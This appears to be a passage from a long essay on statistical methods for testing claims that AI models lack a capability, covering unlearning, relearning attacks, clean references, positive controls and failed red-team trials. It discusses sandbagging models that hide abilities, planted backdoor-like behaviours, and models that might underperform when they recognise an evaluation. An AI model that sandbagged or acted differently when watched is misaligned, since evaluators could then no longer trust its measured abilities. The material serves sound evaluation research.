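Other new methods fail the test. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, present a method that closely matches retraining on a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. They measure the match with a p-value, which reached 0.87 when they unlearned 5% of the authors. A high p-value means only that the test found no difference, and with about 200 questions the test would often miss a difference affecting 20 of them. When they used the method to unlearn WMDP in a different model and then fine-tuned that model, nearly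 all of its biology performance returned within 200 steps. With the two older methods they tested, performance recovered fully even after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text.

Whether fine-tuning recovers forgotten knowledge can depend on the text used. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a model forget the full names of some fictitious authors, then fine-tuned it on either questions about other facts on the same authors or questions asking for the full names of different authors. For one method, after 50 steps of unlearning, the first set recovered nothing however long the fine-tuning went on, while the second recovered the forgotten names after a few updates. An auditor who chose the text by topic, as most people probably would, would have concluded that the names had been removed.

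Yoon and colleagues also saw recovery peak partway through fine-tuning and then fall, so a test run only at the end can miss the recovery. They recommend measuring at every step and reporting the highest score. Working with image classifiers, Ha, Park and Yoon (2026) restored forgotten classes with a different kind of test after the usual relearning tests had mostly failed. They warn in *Unlearning's Blind Spots* that such a failure "does not imply safety".

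### When the test teaches the answers

A test can succeed even against a model with no knowledge to recover, so fine-tuning for longer and trying harder is not necessarily a better test.

Feng and colleagues showed this with Phi-1.5, a small model that Microsoft released before the fictitious-author benchmark existed. They turned the benchmark into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each of 200 authors, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, although the original model had no knowledge of the invented authors to recover. The questions evidently share patterns that help the model answer them, since facts about one invented author shouldn't help with another.

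Some of those patterns can be simple. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing would score 25%. Three language models that saw the options without the questions scored 50% to 55%. Fine-tuning on questions from the same source could teach a model shortcuts like these.

One of O'Brien and colleagues' failed experiments is an even better example. They had trained models on data without text about dangerous biology, then tried to make them even more ignorant by training them on deliberately false biology documents. This often raised the models' scores instead. The researchers suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit such shortcuts.

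Prompts can also carry answers. Feng and colleagues estimate that the 100-token prompt discussed earlier can hold about 1,500 bits, and that it would need about 1,430 to supply the answers. The actual requirement is lower, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the answers right. By the standard formula from information theory, raising accuracy from 25% to 55% on 1,300 four-option questions takes at least 0.29 bits per question, or about 380 bits in total.

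A prompt may have room for the answers without containing them. To show that a prompt could contain answers, Feng and colleagues overfitted a small model to the whole biology test, then used seven of the questions to optimise a prompt on the overfitted model. They added the same prompt before the questions given to the original model, which had never been through unlearning, and its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

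This shows that a gain of 14 points is possible when there is no unlearning to undo. It doesn't prove that the prompt carried answers, since the prompt may have helped the model use what it already knew. The optimiser could also draw answers from the overfitted model, which it couldn't do with a properly unlearned one.

How an auditor scores the answers can also change the result. With one optimised prompt, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but 26.3% when they judged the text it wrote. The prompt may have improved the model's choice of letters without restoring much knowledge to its written answers. An auditor should therefore score the type of output that the absence claim covers.

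A good test raises the score of a model with hidden knowledge more than it raises the score of a model without any, and a stronger attack does not necessarily do this.

### Subtracting what a clean model gains

The remedy is to give a clean reference the same treatment. Fine-tuning can raise an unlearned model's score by teaching it something or by recovering something. It can raise the clean reference's score only by teaching. If it teaches both models equally, then

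recovered = (gain of the unlearned model) − (gain of the clean reference).

In an invented example, an auditor asks each model 1,000 questions, and both start at 30%. After the same fine-tuning, the unlearned model scores 50% and the clean reference 45%. The unlearned model gained 20 points, but a model with nothing to recover gained 15, so the excess is 5 points. The standard error is

√(0.50 × 0.50 / 1000 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 1000) ≈ 0.022,

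which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 9.4 points. This is evidence that some knowledge remained, although much less than the 20-point gain suggests.

The correction changes the recovery rate even more. If the original model scores 75% after the same fine-tuning, the usual recovery rate is 50/75, or 67%. Subtracting the clean reference's 45% from both scores gives 5/30, or 17%.

The interval treats the starting scores as equal and fixed. If the auditor had estimated each of them from a separate sample of 1,000 questions, the interval would widen to about −0.9 to 10.9 and include zero. Asking both models the same questions usually narrows the interval. Suppose that after fine-tuning, 100 questions are answered correctly only by the unlearned model and 50 only by the clean one. If the starting scores are again treated as fixed, the interval is about 2.6 to 7.4. None of these intervals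 accounts for variation between fine-tuning runs, which the auditor can measure only by repeating the runs.

Suppose both models had ended at 45%. The excess would be zero, with an interval of about −4.4 to 4.4 points. The test would not have found hidden knowledge, but it would not have ruled out a recovery of 4 points either. Whether a recovery of that size is small enough to accept depends on the margin the auditor agreed on beforehand.

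The assumption that fine-tuning teaches both models equally can fail, because unlearning sometimes damages a model so that it learns more slowly. If the damaged model in the example learned only 8 of its 20 points from the fine-tuning, the other 12 came from recovery, but the subtraction would still give 5. An auditor can check for this by teaching both models something new and unrelated and comparing how fast they learn it.

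Any rule for selecting results also has to apply to both models. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, measured accuracy after each of six passes through the data, and kept the best result. The 31.2% for the model that never saw the birthdays is also the best of several results. On 157 questions, a guessing model's score has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so the best of several tries could easily be 6 points above chance. If the auditor compares the unlearned model's peak with the clean model's average, some of the difference will be due to luck.

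O'Brien and colleagues made this comparison. They took one model trained on unfiltered data and one trained on filtered data, and fine-tuned both on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after removing any that touched on the dangerous topics. On the biology questions least open to shortcuts, the unfiltered model's score rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered model's from 33.9% to 35.8%. Practice with the format raised each score by about 2 points, and the two gains differed by 0.1 points.

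Fine-tuning on text unrelated to the subject also keeps the correction small. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology didn't improve, but an unfiltered model whose knowledge they had suppressed by further training quickly regained it. Since the Wikipedia text taught the filtered models nothing useful for the test, it's reasonable to read the unfiltered model's gain as recovery.

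Most auditors of a large model have no reference model that was never trained on the deleted data. If a developer added the facts by fine-tuning, the model from before that step can serve as the reference. For pretraining data, an auditor can sometimes make the comparison within a single model. If the company had held back a random half of its letters from training, the auditor could fine-tune the model on some of the deleted letters, then test it on other deleted letters and on the held-back ones. The model was never trained on the held-back letters, so its improvement on them estimates what the fine-tuning taught. This also accounts for damage from unlearning, since both scores come from the same damaged model.

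### Models that never learned the subject

*Deep Ignorance* reports a relearning test on models that mostly lacked the knowledge from the start. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out documents that contained terms related to dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific papers on the subject, and the filtered models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps. The longest earlier test in their survey of similar work ran for 3,000 steps, and methods that suppress knowledge after training typically fail within a few hundred.

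The filtered models' slow progress is good evidence that a few steps of fine-tuning can't teach this subject to just any model. This makes it much more likely that the fast recoveries elsewhere came from knowledge already in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues have released the filtered models, so other researchers can use them as clean references. These references are only approximate because the models still scored 34% to 35% on the questions least open to shortcuts, although they performed at chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

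The experiment doesn't show what would happen at 100,000 steps. Its 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of what the models trained on, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that this budget is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. With enough of the right text, the models would presumably learn the subject, as the unfiltered model did. Anyone able to run a hundred steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost.

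They expect good data to be harder to get, and note that making the WMDP data sets and questions cost over $200,000. This is plausible, but they also say that it is not well understood how the effort spent on data affects the results. They tuned their attacks, but say they still give only a lower bound on the worst behaviour.

A model that lacks knowledge can still use information someone gives it. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and such passages together. So even if the knowledge is absent from the weights, an attacker with a search tool could still get the model to answer correctly.

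### Using fine-tuning to anticipate better prompts

Relearning tests may be relevant even to a company that never releases its model's weights. Its users can only send prompts, but an auditor who tries a few prompts learns little about the ones someone will invent next year. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether attacks that change a model's weights or internal activity can give some warning of those future prompts.

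They used eight methods to unlearn dangerous biology from one Llama 3 model and saved several versions of each, for a total of 65 models. Against every model they ran five attacks through the prompt and six that tampered with the model itself. These are WMDP biology scores for the best version from four of the methods:

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
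| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Fine-tuning undid representation rerouting within 16 steps, although an auditor with only the prompt attacks would have concluded that the method worked almost perfectly. TAR held up much better, but it damaged the model's fluency so badly that little useful capability remained.

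On 64 of 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks. Che and colleagues then tested a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of 65 models. In these experiments, the fine-tuning score was usually a cautious estimate of what a new prompt could achieve.

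It is less useful for predicting *how much* a new prompt will achieve. Gentler forms of tampering, such as deleting some weights or fine-tuning on harmless text, correlated better with the success of prompts. When Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict the worst result from any prompt attack, adding tampering attacks raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. Some of that increase may come from having more attacks to choose from.

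Fine-tuning is not guaranteed to find everything a prompt can, so the counts of 64 and 60 are observations about these models only. The 65 models all descend from one original, and versions produced by the same method resemble one another, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent cases. On five of them, the Institute's prompts recovered more than either fine-tuning attack, so an auditor who relied on fine-tuning alone would have set the limit too low. The estimate can also be too cautious, because fine-tuning on biology papers may teach the model new knowledge as well as recover what it already had. That error is on the safe side for a company deciding whether a chatbot is safe to offer, but an auditor making a claim about what remains in the weights still has to subtract a clean model's gain.

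## Checking that the attack could have succeeded

When an attack fails, the evaluator needs to know how often it would have succeeded if the capability had been there. The only direct way to find out is to run the same attack on models whose abilities are already known. A clean reference doesn't help here, because it shows how much of an attack's gain came from teaching, and a failed attack has no gain to correct.

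### What a run of failures is worth

Suppose a developer claims that its new model can't take over a simulated company network. A red team, a group that tries to disprove such claims, gets a week with the model and fails. As before, q1 is the probability that a campaign like this succeeds if the model has the capability, and q0 is the probability if the model lacks it.

The campaign fails with probability 1 − q1 in the first case and 1 − q0 in the second. If campaigns are independent, these probabilities multiply, so n failures have a likelihood ratio of

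[(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]ⁿ.

After a failed attack, the evaluator multiplies the odds that the capability is present by the ratio of two probabilities, that of failure if the capability is present and that of failure if it is absent. With q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1, these are 0.1 and 0.9, so one failure divides the odds by 9.

Now suppose the red team consists of expert hackers who could usually take over the network with any chatbot, or without one. They succeed with 90% of capable models and 85% of incapable ones. Kaur uses these two pairs of rates to show why an attack's success rate is a poor measure of what its failure means:

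| Rates | Factor favouring absence after 1 failure | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.1 | 9 | 729 | 59,049 |
| q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.85 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 7.6 |

Five failures by the experts are weaker evidence than one failure by the first team, although both teams succeed with 90% of capable models.

The formula depends on the ratio of the two failure rates. If the experts raised q1 to 0.99 while q0 stayed at 0.85, each failure would favour absence by a factor of 15, compared with the first team's 9. But they would also succeed with 85% of the models that lack the capability, so an honest developer would rarely have a failure to report. Once q0 is low, lowering it further hardly matters. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0 would raise the first team's factor only from 9 to 10, while raising q1 from 0.9 to 0.99 would raise it to 90.

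### Measuring both rates

To estimate q1, the evaluator runs the attack on *positive controls*, which are models known to have the capability. For data traces, canaries serve as the positive controls. To estimate q0, the evaluator runs the attack on clean references, such as the models O'Brien and colleagues trained on data filtered to remove dangerous biology.

Suppose the red team succeeds on 9 of 10 positive controls, the evaluator takes q0 to be 0.1, and three campaigns against the new model fail. If q1 is set to the observed rate of 0.9, the failures favour absence by a factor of 729. But ten controls give only a rough estimate of q1. An attack with a true success rate of 0.61 would succeed on at least 9 of 10 controls about 5% of the time, so the 95% lower limit on q1 is about 0.61. With that value, the factor is (0.9/0.39)³, or about 12.

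| Rates used | Factor favouring absence | Probability of the capability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.1 | 729 | 0.1% |
| q1 averaged over its plausible values, q0 = 0.1 | 66 | 1.5% |
| q1 = 0.61, q0 = 0.1 | 12 | 8% |
| q1 = 0.61, q0 = 0.39 | 3.6 | 22% |

The result in the second row comes from treating every value of q1 as equally likely at first, updating on the 9 successes, and averaging the probability of three failures over the updated distribution. It is far below 729 because all three campaigns are likely to fail if q1 is low. This is probably the best single summary, though a cautious evaluator would also report the 12.

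The last row drops the assumption that q0 is 0.1. If that figure came from one success on ten clean references, the 95% upper limit on q0 is 0.39, and three failed campaigns become fairly weak evidence. More controls would help a lot. With 90 successes on 100 controls, the lower limit on q1 would be about 0.84, and the factor would be about 165 if q0 is 0.1.

If the ten controls are all campaigns against one capable model, they show how much luck affects the result on that model. They reveal little about how often the attack works on other capable models, including the developer's new model if it has the capability.

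An attack can fail by chance even when the capability is present. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos solved a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, but only in 3 of 10 attempts. A model with a 30% success rate fails three attempts in a row about a third of the time. If an evaluator had stopped after three failures, the result would have favoured absence by a factor of at most about 3, even with a q0 of zero.

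The evaluator also has to establish that each control has the capability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) count a model as having a capability if it performs well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't provide the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary, because a model that knew no French could use the dictionary to translate.

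A model's documentation isn't enough to establish that it has a planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on thirteen public models, each with a documented planted behaviour. Under criteria fixed in advance, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the 95% interval for its excess over an ordinary model had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. If an evaluator had used all thirteen as controls, some of the attack's apparent misses might have been correct negative results.

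The paper's own detection method then worked on all seven models, which puts the 95% lower limit on q1 at 0.65. This limit applies only to models that show their behaviour clearly, because the check removed the subtle ones. An evaluator who screens controls this way gets a cleaner estimate of q1 for obvious cases, but should expect a lower q1 if the target is subtle.

### What models with hidden abilities have shown

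A model that has a capability but performs badly when tested is a harder control than one that openly displays it. Greenblatt and colleagues started the practice of testing elicitation on models with a deliberately hidden ability. Because they built the models, they could confirm that the ability was still there and measure how much of it an attack without inside knowledge recovered.

Researchers hid models' abilities in coding, mathematics, criticising code and answering multiple-choice questions, and fine-tuning recovered most of them. On tasks with long answers, a single correct demonstration was often enough. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from and is easier to memorise.

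The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Demonstrations from a weaker model often left performance well short of the hidden level, no matter how many there were. The researchers point out that this weakens conclusions from evaluations such as Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier Claude. The problem gets worse when a model may be better at the task than anyone who could write a demonstration.

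Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers without showing the model any, was less reliable. It recovered most of the hidden coding ability, but it did worse on mathematics when the model's visible answers were so poor that there was little to reward. So q1 depends on the kind of fine-tuning, and a value measured with expert demonstrations can't be used for a test where no expert was available.

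In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and two partner organisations published a harder version of this exercise in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). *Sandbagging* is underperforming on a test while retaining the ability to do better. One team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, had hidden abilities, and the other three were benign but often had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team, the attackers, didn't know which models were hiding anything and had to work it out.

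In the first phase, the second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly and suspected all three benign ones. It also said it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

Prompting caused many of these mistakes. Cedar improved less from the team's prompts than some benign models did, and benign models sometimes improved with prompts unrelated to the task. The team compared Cedar with a trusted benign model, but this misled them because different benign models responded to different prompts. For this attack, q1 was low, and q0 was high enough that even a success was weak evidence.

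In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and was allowed to fine-tune. Training on one correct demonstration of a task restored full performance on that task in both models with hidden abilities. This exposed Cedar, but the team's final score was still only two out of five.

A failed attack on Oak led the team to drop a correct verdict. Oak underperformed only on one set of hacking challenges. The team suspected it in the first phase, after a prompt raised its score on those challenges by 8 percentage points. In the second phase, the team ran out of time to train Oak on the challenges themselves, so it trained Oak on other tasks and looked for an improvement on the challenges. It found none and changed its verdict to benign. Later analysis showed that one demonstration of the right task would have raised Oak's score by about 36 points. The attack had a high q1 against Cedar,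 which underperformed on many tasks, but a q1 near zero against Oak.

The benign models also improved in some cases, which is why q0 matters. One gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions after training on a single example. On tic-tac-toe, training brought most models close to a perfect score, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. Oak's gain of 36 points was misleading, since its hidden ability was worth only about 13 points.

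Whether gains like these are false positives depends on the developer's claim. If the claim is that the model isn't hiding anything, a benign model that gains 10 points can set off a false alarm. If the claim is that the model can't reach some dangerous score even with fine-tuning, a benign model's gain is a real improvement that an attacker could also get, and the claim fails only if the model reaches that score. Taylor and colleagues conclude that it may be more practical to remove underperformance by training than to detect it. That suits a developer making the second kind of claim, who doesn't need to know why the score was low.

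### From the controls to the target

All of this measures q1 on controls, and the formula needs q1 for the target. Let h be the probability that the target, if it has the capability, differs from the controls in some way that defeats every campaign. The probability of n failures when the capability is present is then

h + (1 − h)(1 − q1)ⁿ.

With h = 0.1, q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1, three failures favour absence by a factor of about 7, compared with 729 if h were zero. Running more campaigns doesn't help. Ten straight failures give a factor of only 3.5, because by then a model without the capability would probably have set off a false alarm. Even if q0 were zero, the factor could never exceed 1/h, which is 10 here. When h is more than a few percent, it affects the result more than repeating the attack does.

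Results on different kinds of control give some idea of h, which nobody can measure directly. The thirteen models came from the collection built for *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Its main set has 56 models, covering 14 planted behaviours that were each trained in four ways. An AI agent investigated each model with various tools and then made ten guesses about what was planted. Averaged over tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest.

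If q0 were zero and the runs were independent, five failures would favour absence by a factor of about 37 at the first rate and 3.5 at the second. An evaluator who had built only the easy kind of control would report the factor of 37. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that testing tools on a single kind of model risks "building false confidence", and say that nobody knows which kind best resembles future models.

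Success rates also vary widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. With ordinary chat alone, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs, compared with 14 of 16 when it had a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words. Someone who assumed the average rate would have taken the fifteen failures with chat alone as overwhelming evidence that the bias was absent. These figures are also for q1 alone. Since the agent always submits ten guesses, an evaluator would have to run it on a model without the planted behaviour to see how often that behaviour appears among the guesses anyway.

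Planted abilities may be easier to recover than ones that a model acquired and hid during its original training. Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this with small models on an artificial task. Models that had the ability hidden from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to recover it as models that had it hidden afterwards. They still recovered it from a small number of examples, but an evaluator who stopped at the number that worked on the easier models could have missed it. Greenblatt and colleagues note that they had trained most of their models to do the task well before hiding the ability, which may have made it easier to recover than a naturally acquired one.

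*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) provides some evidence about which similarities matter. It tests a method that adjusts one component of a model's internal activity. On eleven models with hidden abilities, the method recovered between 94% and 101% of the missing performance, about as much as fine-tuning. An adjustment worked out on primary-school science questions also recovered knowledge about hazardous subjects, but the right adjustment depended on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the underperformance.

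A control may not need to contain anything dangerous, which helps the evaluator. But it should underperform for the same reason as the target, and the evaluator usually doesn't know whether the target is underperforming, let alone why.

The worst case is a target that recognises the test. Kaur points out that if a model behaves differently when it infers it is being evaluated, the q1 measured on controls is too high for that model. Taylor and colleagues are unsure whether such a model would be easier or harder to expose than theirs, which never had to reason about when to underperform. A model that did might reveal this in its written reasoning. It might also resist elicitation in ways their models couldn't, for instance by doing well during fine-tuning and then underperforming again on tasks it takes to be outside training.

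They say their game gives no quantitative guarantee. They used ten models across a practice round and the final game, and four of them had hidden abilities. Even a perfect record on those four would put the 95% lower limit on q1 at only 0.47. That limit also assumes the target is a random draw from the same population, which it clearly isn't, since both of the final game's models with hidden abilities came from a single Llama model.

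So the results on hidden abilities are more useful for ruling methods out than for certifying them. An evaluator should not rely on failed prompts alone if prompting misses an ability that someone planted on purpose. If fine-tuning finds every planted ability, it belongs in the evaluation, but q1 for the real target is still partly a guess. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes fine-tuning on correct demonstrations as the most widely adopted approach.

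### How much effort is enough

An attack's q1 also depends on how much time and computing power go into it, and can be zero if there is too little of either. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens. At a smaller budget, capable and incapable models would all have failed every time. With q1 and q0 both zero, the likelihood ratio would have been exactly 1, so even a thousand failures would not have been evidence that a model lacked the capability.

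About 8% of AISI's shorter hacking tasks were solved only when the budget was 10 million tokens or more. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated length of tasks the best models could complete from roughly 2 hours of human work to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones. An evaluator who sets the budget using an older model as the control may therefore stop too early when testing a newer model.

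AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it sets by checking whether results have stopped improving as the budget grows. This is a sensible check. On a set of medical questions, for example, every model levelled off within its usual budget. But a flat curve is a safer reason to stop adding computing time than to stop adding other kinds of effort. In Le and colleagues' experiments, performance stayed low until the adjustment passed a threshold, then recovered. An evaluator who had tried a few weak settings and seen no improvement would have had no sign that a stronger one would work.

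Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says elicitation has no clear stopping point, because further improvement is always possible. One conservative option is to put in more effort, adjusted for quality, than a malicious user probably would. The paper describes this as likely too conservative to be a good use of safety effort, and leaves the right amount as "an open question".

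This is easier to check when the claim is about a stated attacker, because the claim already names a budget. The evaluator should use at least that much and measure q1 at the same level. Developers have begun to write this into their policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that ties elicitation resources to those available to the actors in its threat models. The reviewers scored the policy at 75% on this point and wanted to know what resources the developer assumed those actors had and how much computing power it would use for fine-tuning.

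Attackers improve after the test is over, and a developer can't take back weights it has published. Better elicitation alone can make a large difference. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. It also describes elicitation as part science and part craft, with methods that often transfer poorly between models and tasks. This poor transfer is a reason to measure q1 again for each new kind of target.

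*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) therefore asks for elicitation that gets close to the model's ceiling, or a justified way to extrapolate from the observed score to that ceiling. Neither is easy to demonstrate. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) accepts indirect evidence instead. It asks developers to document the elicitation and submit the transcripts to independent reviewers, and it treats fine-tuning as a sign that the effort was adequate. It assumes, without evidence, that the model did not deliberately underperform. Reviewers can catch careless work, but a careful attack can still have a low q1, as the auditing game showed.

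Positive controls test the attack effort directly, provided the evaluator treats the controls and the target alike. Suppose a red team spends three months refining its attack on the ten controls, succeeds on nine, and then has one week with the new model. The 0.9 success rate is for an attack fitted to those controls over three months. For a fairer estimate, the evaluator could give the team one week with each of several controls it has never seen, without revealing which models have the capability. Mixing in a few clean references would also measure q0.

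## How many failed trials a claim needs

Controls show how often an attack succeeds when it should. The evaluator must also decide how many times to run it on the target. Developers often report that a model gave no harmful answers to a certain number of prompts. That number limits what they can claim, however good the prompts are.

### The upper limit after zero successes

Suppose each prompt has the same probability p of drawing out a harmful answer, independently of the others. All n prompts then fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

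(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

AdvBench, a widely used public set of requests for harmful content, has 520 prompts. If all of them fail, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one success would have been more than 95%.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is roughly 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought this *rule of three* to doctors' attention in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) repeated it for surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications, and recommended it for more than 30 cases. With ten cases, the rule gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

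| Prompts with no harmful answer | 95% upper limit | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 1% | If it is 0.1% | If it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 0 | 5% | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 0 | about 0 | 5% |

A model that gives one harmful answer in a thousand would therefore pass a 520-prompt test 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 2,995 prompts. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100, so none is big enough to detect a rate of 0.1% that reliably, although seven are big enough for a rate of 1%.

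A test that allows no harmful answers also fails many models that are good enough. If a model's true rate is 0.05%, half the 0.1% that a 3,000-prompt test is meant to rule out, it will still give at least one harmful answer 78% of the time. An evaluator can decide in advance to allow one harmful answer, but then needs about 4,740 prompts to support the same limit. This raises the model's chance of passing from 22% to only 31%.

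The upper limit is not an estimate of the rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using it as a cautious estimate can backfire in later calculations. Suppose two models have clean records, one on 520 prompts and the other on 5,200. Anyone who treats the limits as rates will conclude that the first model is ten times as dangerous, when the only known difference is that it was tested on fewer prompts. *The First Positive*, a paper on medical testing, gives a more extreme example. After no false positives in 13,000 tests, the probability that a positive result is correct is 1.7% if the false positive rate is at its upper limit and 100% if it is zero.

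Winkler and colleagues prefer to combine the result with what the evaluator already knows, expressed as a prior distribution. That is better for forecasting, but the choice of prior matters a lot when there are no successes. After 520 prompts without a success, two standard priors meant to express ignorance give average success rates of 0.19% and 0.10%. For a developer's claim of absence, I expect most readers to prefer the limit, because they can use it without accepting the developer's prior.

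The limit also applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. If a model gives harmful answers only in Welsh and all 520 prompts are in English, the 0.57% limit is correct for English prompts but does not apply to Welsh ones. Kaur makes the general point that a clean run on one distribution of prompts puts no limit on the rate under another unless a further assumption links the two. By one measure, prompts in two public test suites were about three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. That comparison covers ordinary use, but the test prompts may be closer to what real attackers type.

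The limit also depends on how accurately the answers are scored. If the grading program catches only half of the harmful answers, 520 clean results put an upper limit of about 1.15% on the rate of harmful answers, twice the original figure.

### When 520 prompts are not 520 trials

Test designers usually write a few templates and vary the wording, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. The *intra-cluster correlation* ρ measures how similar the results from one template are. With m prompts per template, the standard correction divides the number of prompts by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

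Putting 153 into the formula for the limit gives 1.9% instead of 0.57%. Kaur warns that this method is rough, because the correction is for how much an average varies, not how likely a run of zeros is. A more careful calculation lets the success rate vary between templates according to a beta distribution. With the same correlation, it gives a limit of about 1.2%, still double the original.

An evaluator can't estimate the correlation from a clean run, because the results don't vary. The estimate has to come from other models or from an earlier version of this one. Without an estimate, the cautious choice is to count each template once, which leaves 21 trials and a limit of 13%.

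Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, counts questions rather than answers for this reason. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad advice can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, and in Nadaf's experiment 27.7% of such a model's answers were misaligned. When Nadaf blocked a pattern of internal activity during the fine-tuning, the model gave no misaligned answers to any of 83 questions. Each model answered 8 of the questions 50 times and the other 75 four times, for a total of 700 answers. Treating the answers as independent would give a limit of 0.43%, while counting questions gives 3.5%. Both limits are far below 27.7%, so the blocking worked on questions like these, but only the 0.43% limit would support a claim that fewer than 1% of answers are still misaligned.

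A whole adaptive campaign counts as one trial, so showing that such campaigns succeed less than 10% of the time takes 29 failures in a row, and showing that they succeed less than 5% of the time takes 59. At a week per campaign, one team would need more than a year to run 59. With good controls, a few failed campaigns can still be strong evidence of absence, but they can't support a low upper limit on the success rate.

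### Making presence the null hypothesis

The zero-success limit suits claims where a clean model would almost never succeed. On four-choice questions a model that knows nothing still scores about 25%, so the useful comparison is with a clean reference. Call the unlearned model's true accuracy minus the clean reference's Δ, and the margin m. The ordinary test takes Δ = 0 as its null hypothesis, and a developer can avoid rejecting it by asking very few questions. Reversing the hypotheses removes that advantage:

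H0: Δ ≥ m, the remaining effect is at least the margin.
H1: Δ < m, the remaining effect is smaller than the margin.

The evaluator rejects H0 at the 5% level if the observed difference is more than 1.645 standard errors below m. This is the same as checking that the one-sided 95% upper limit on Δ is below m. A small test now works against the developer, because it will produce a high upper limit.

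A developer who claims that two models are *equivalent* also has to rule out Δ ≤ −m. The *two one-sided tests* procedure runs both tests at the 5% level and declares equivalence only if both reject. The chance of a false declaration is at most 5%, because Δ can't be both above m and below −m. The evaluator can apply the procedure by checking whether the 90% confidence interval for Δ lies entirely between −m and m.

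The one-sided version is enough when only extra knowledge would matter, as in a claim that a model knows no more dangerous biology than a clean one. A claim that the two models are indistinguishable needs both tests, because over-unlearning can push a model's score below the reference's. Even for the biology claim, a score far below 25% should worry the evaluator, because a model has to know something about the right answers to avoid them that consistently.

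These results, all invented, compare the ordinary test with the reversed one, using a 5-point margin and a clean reference that scores 25%:

| Questions for each model | Observed difference | 90% interval | Ordinary one-sided test | Equivalence within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
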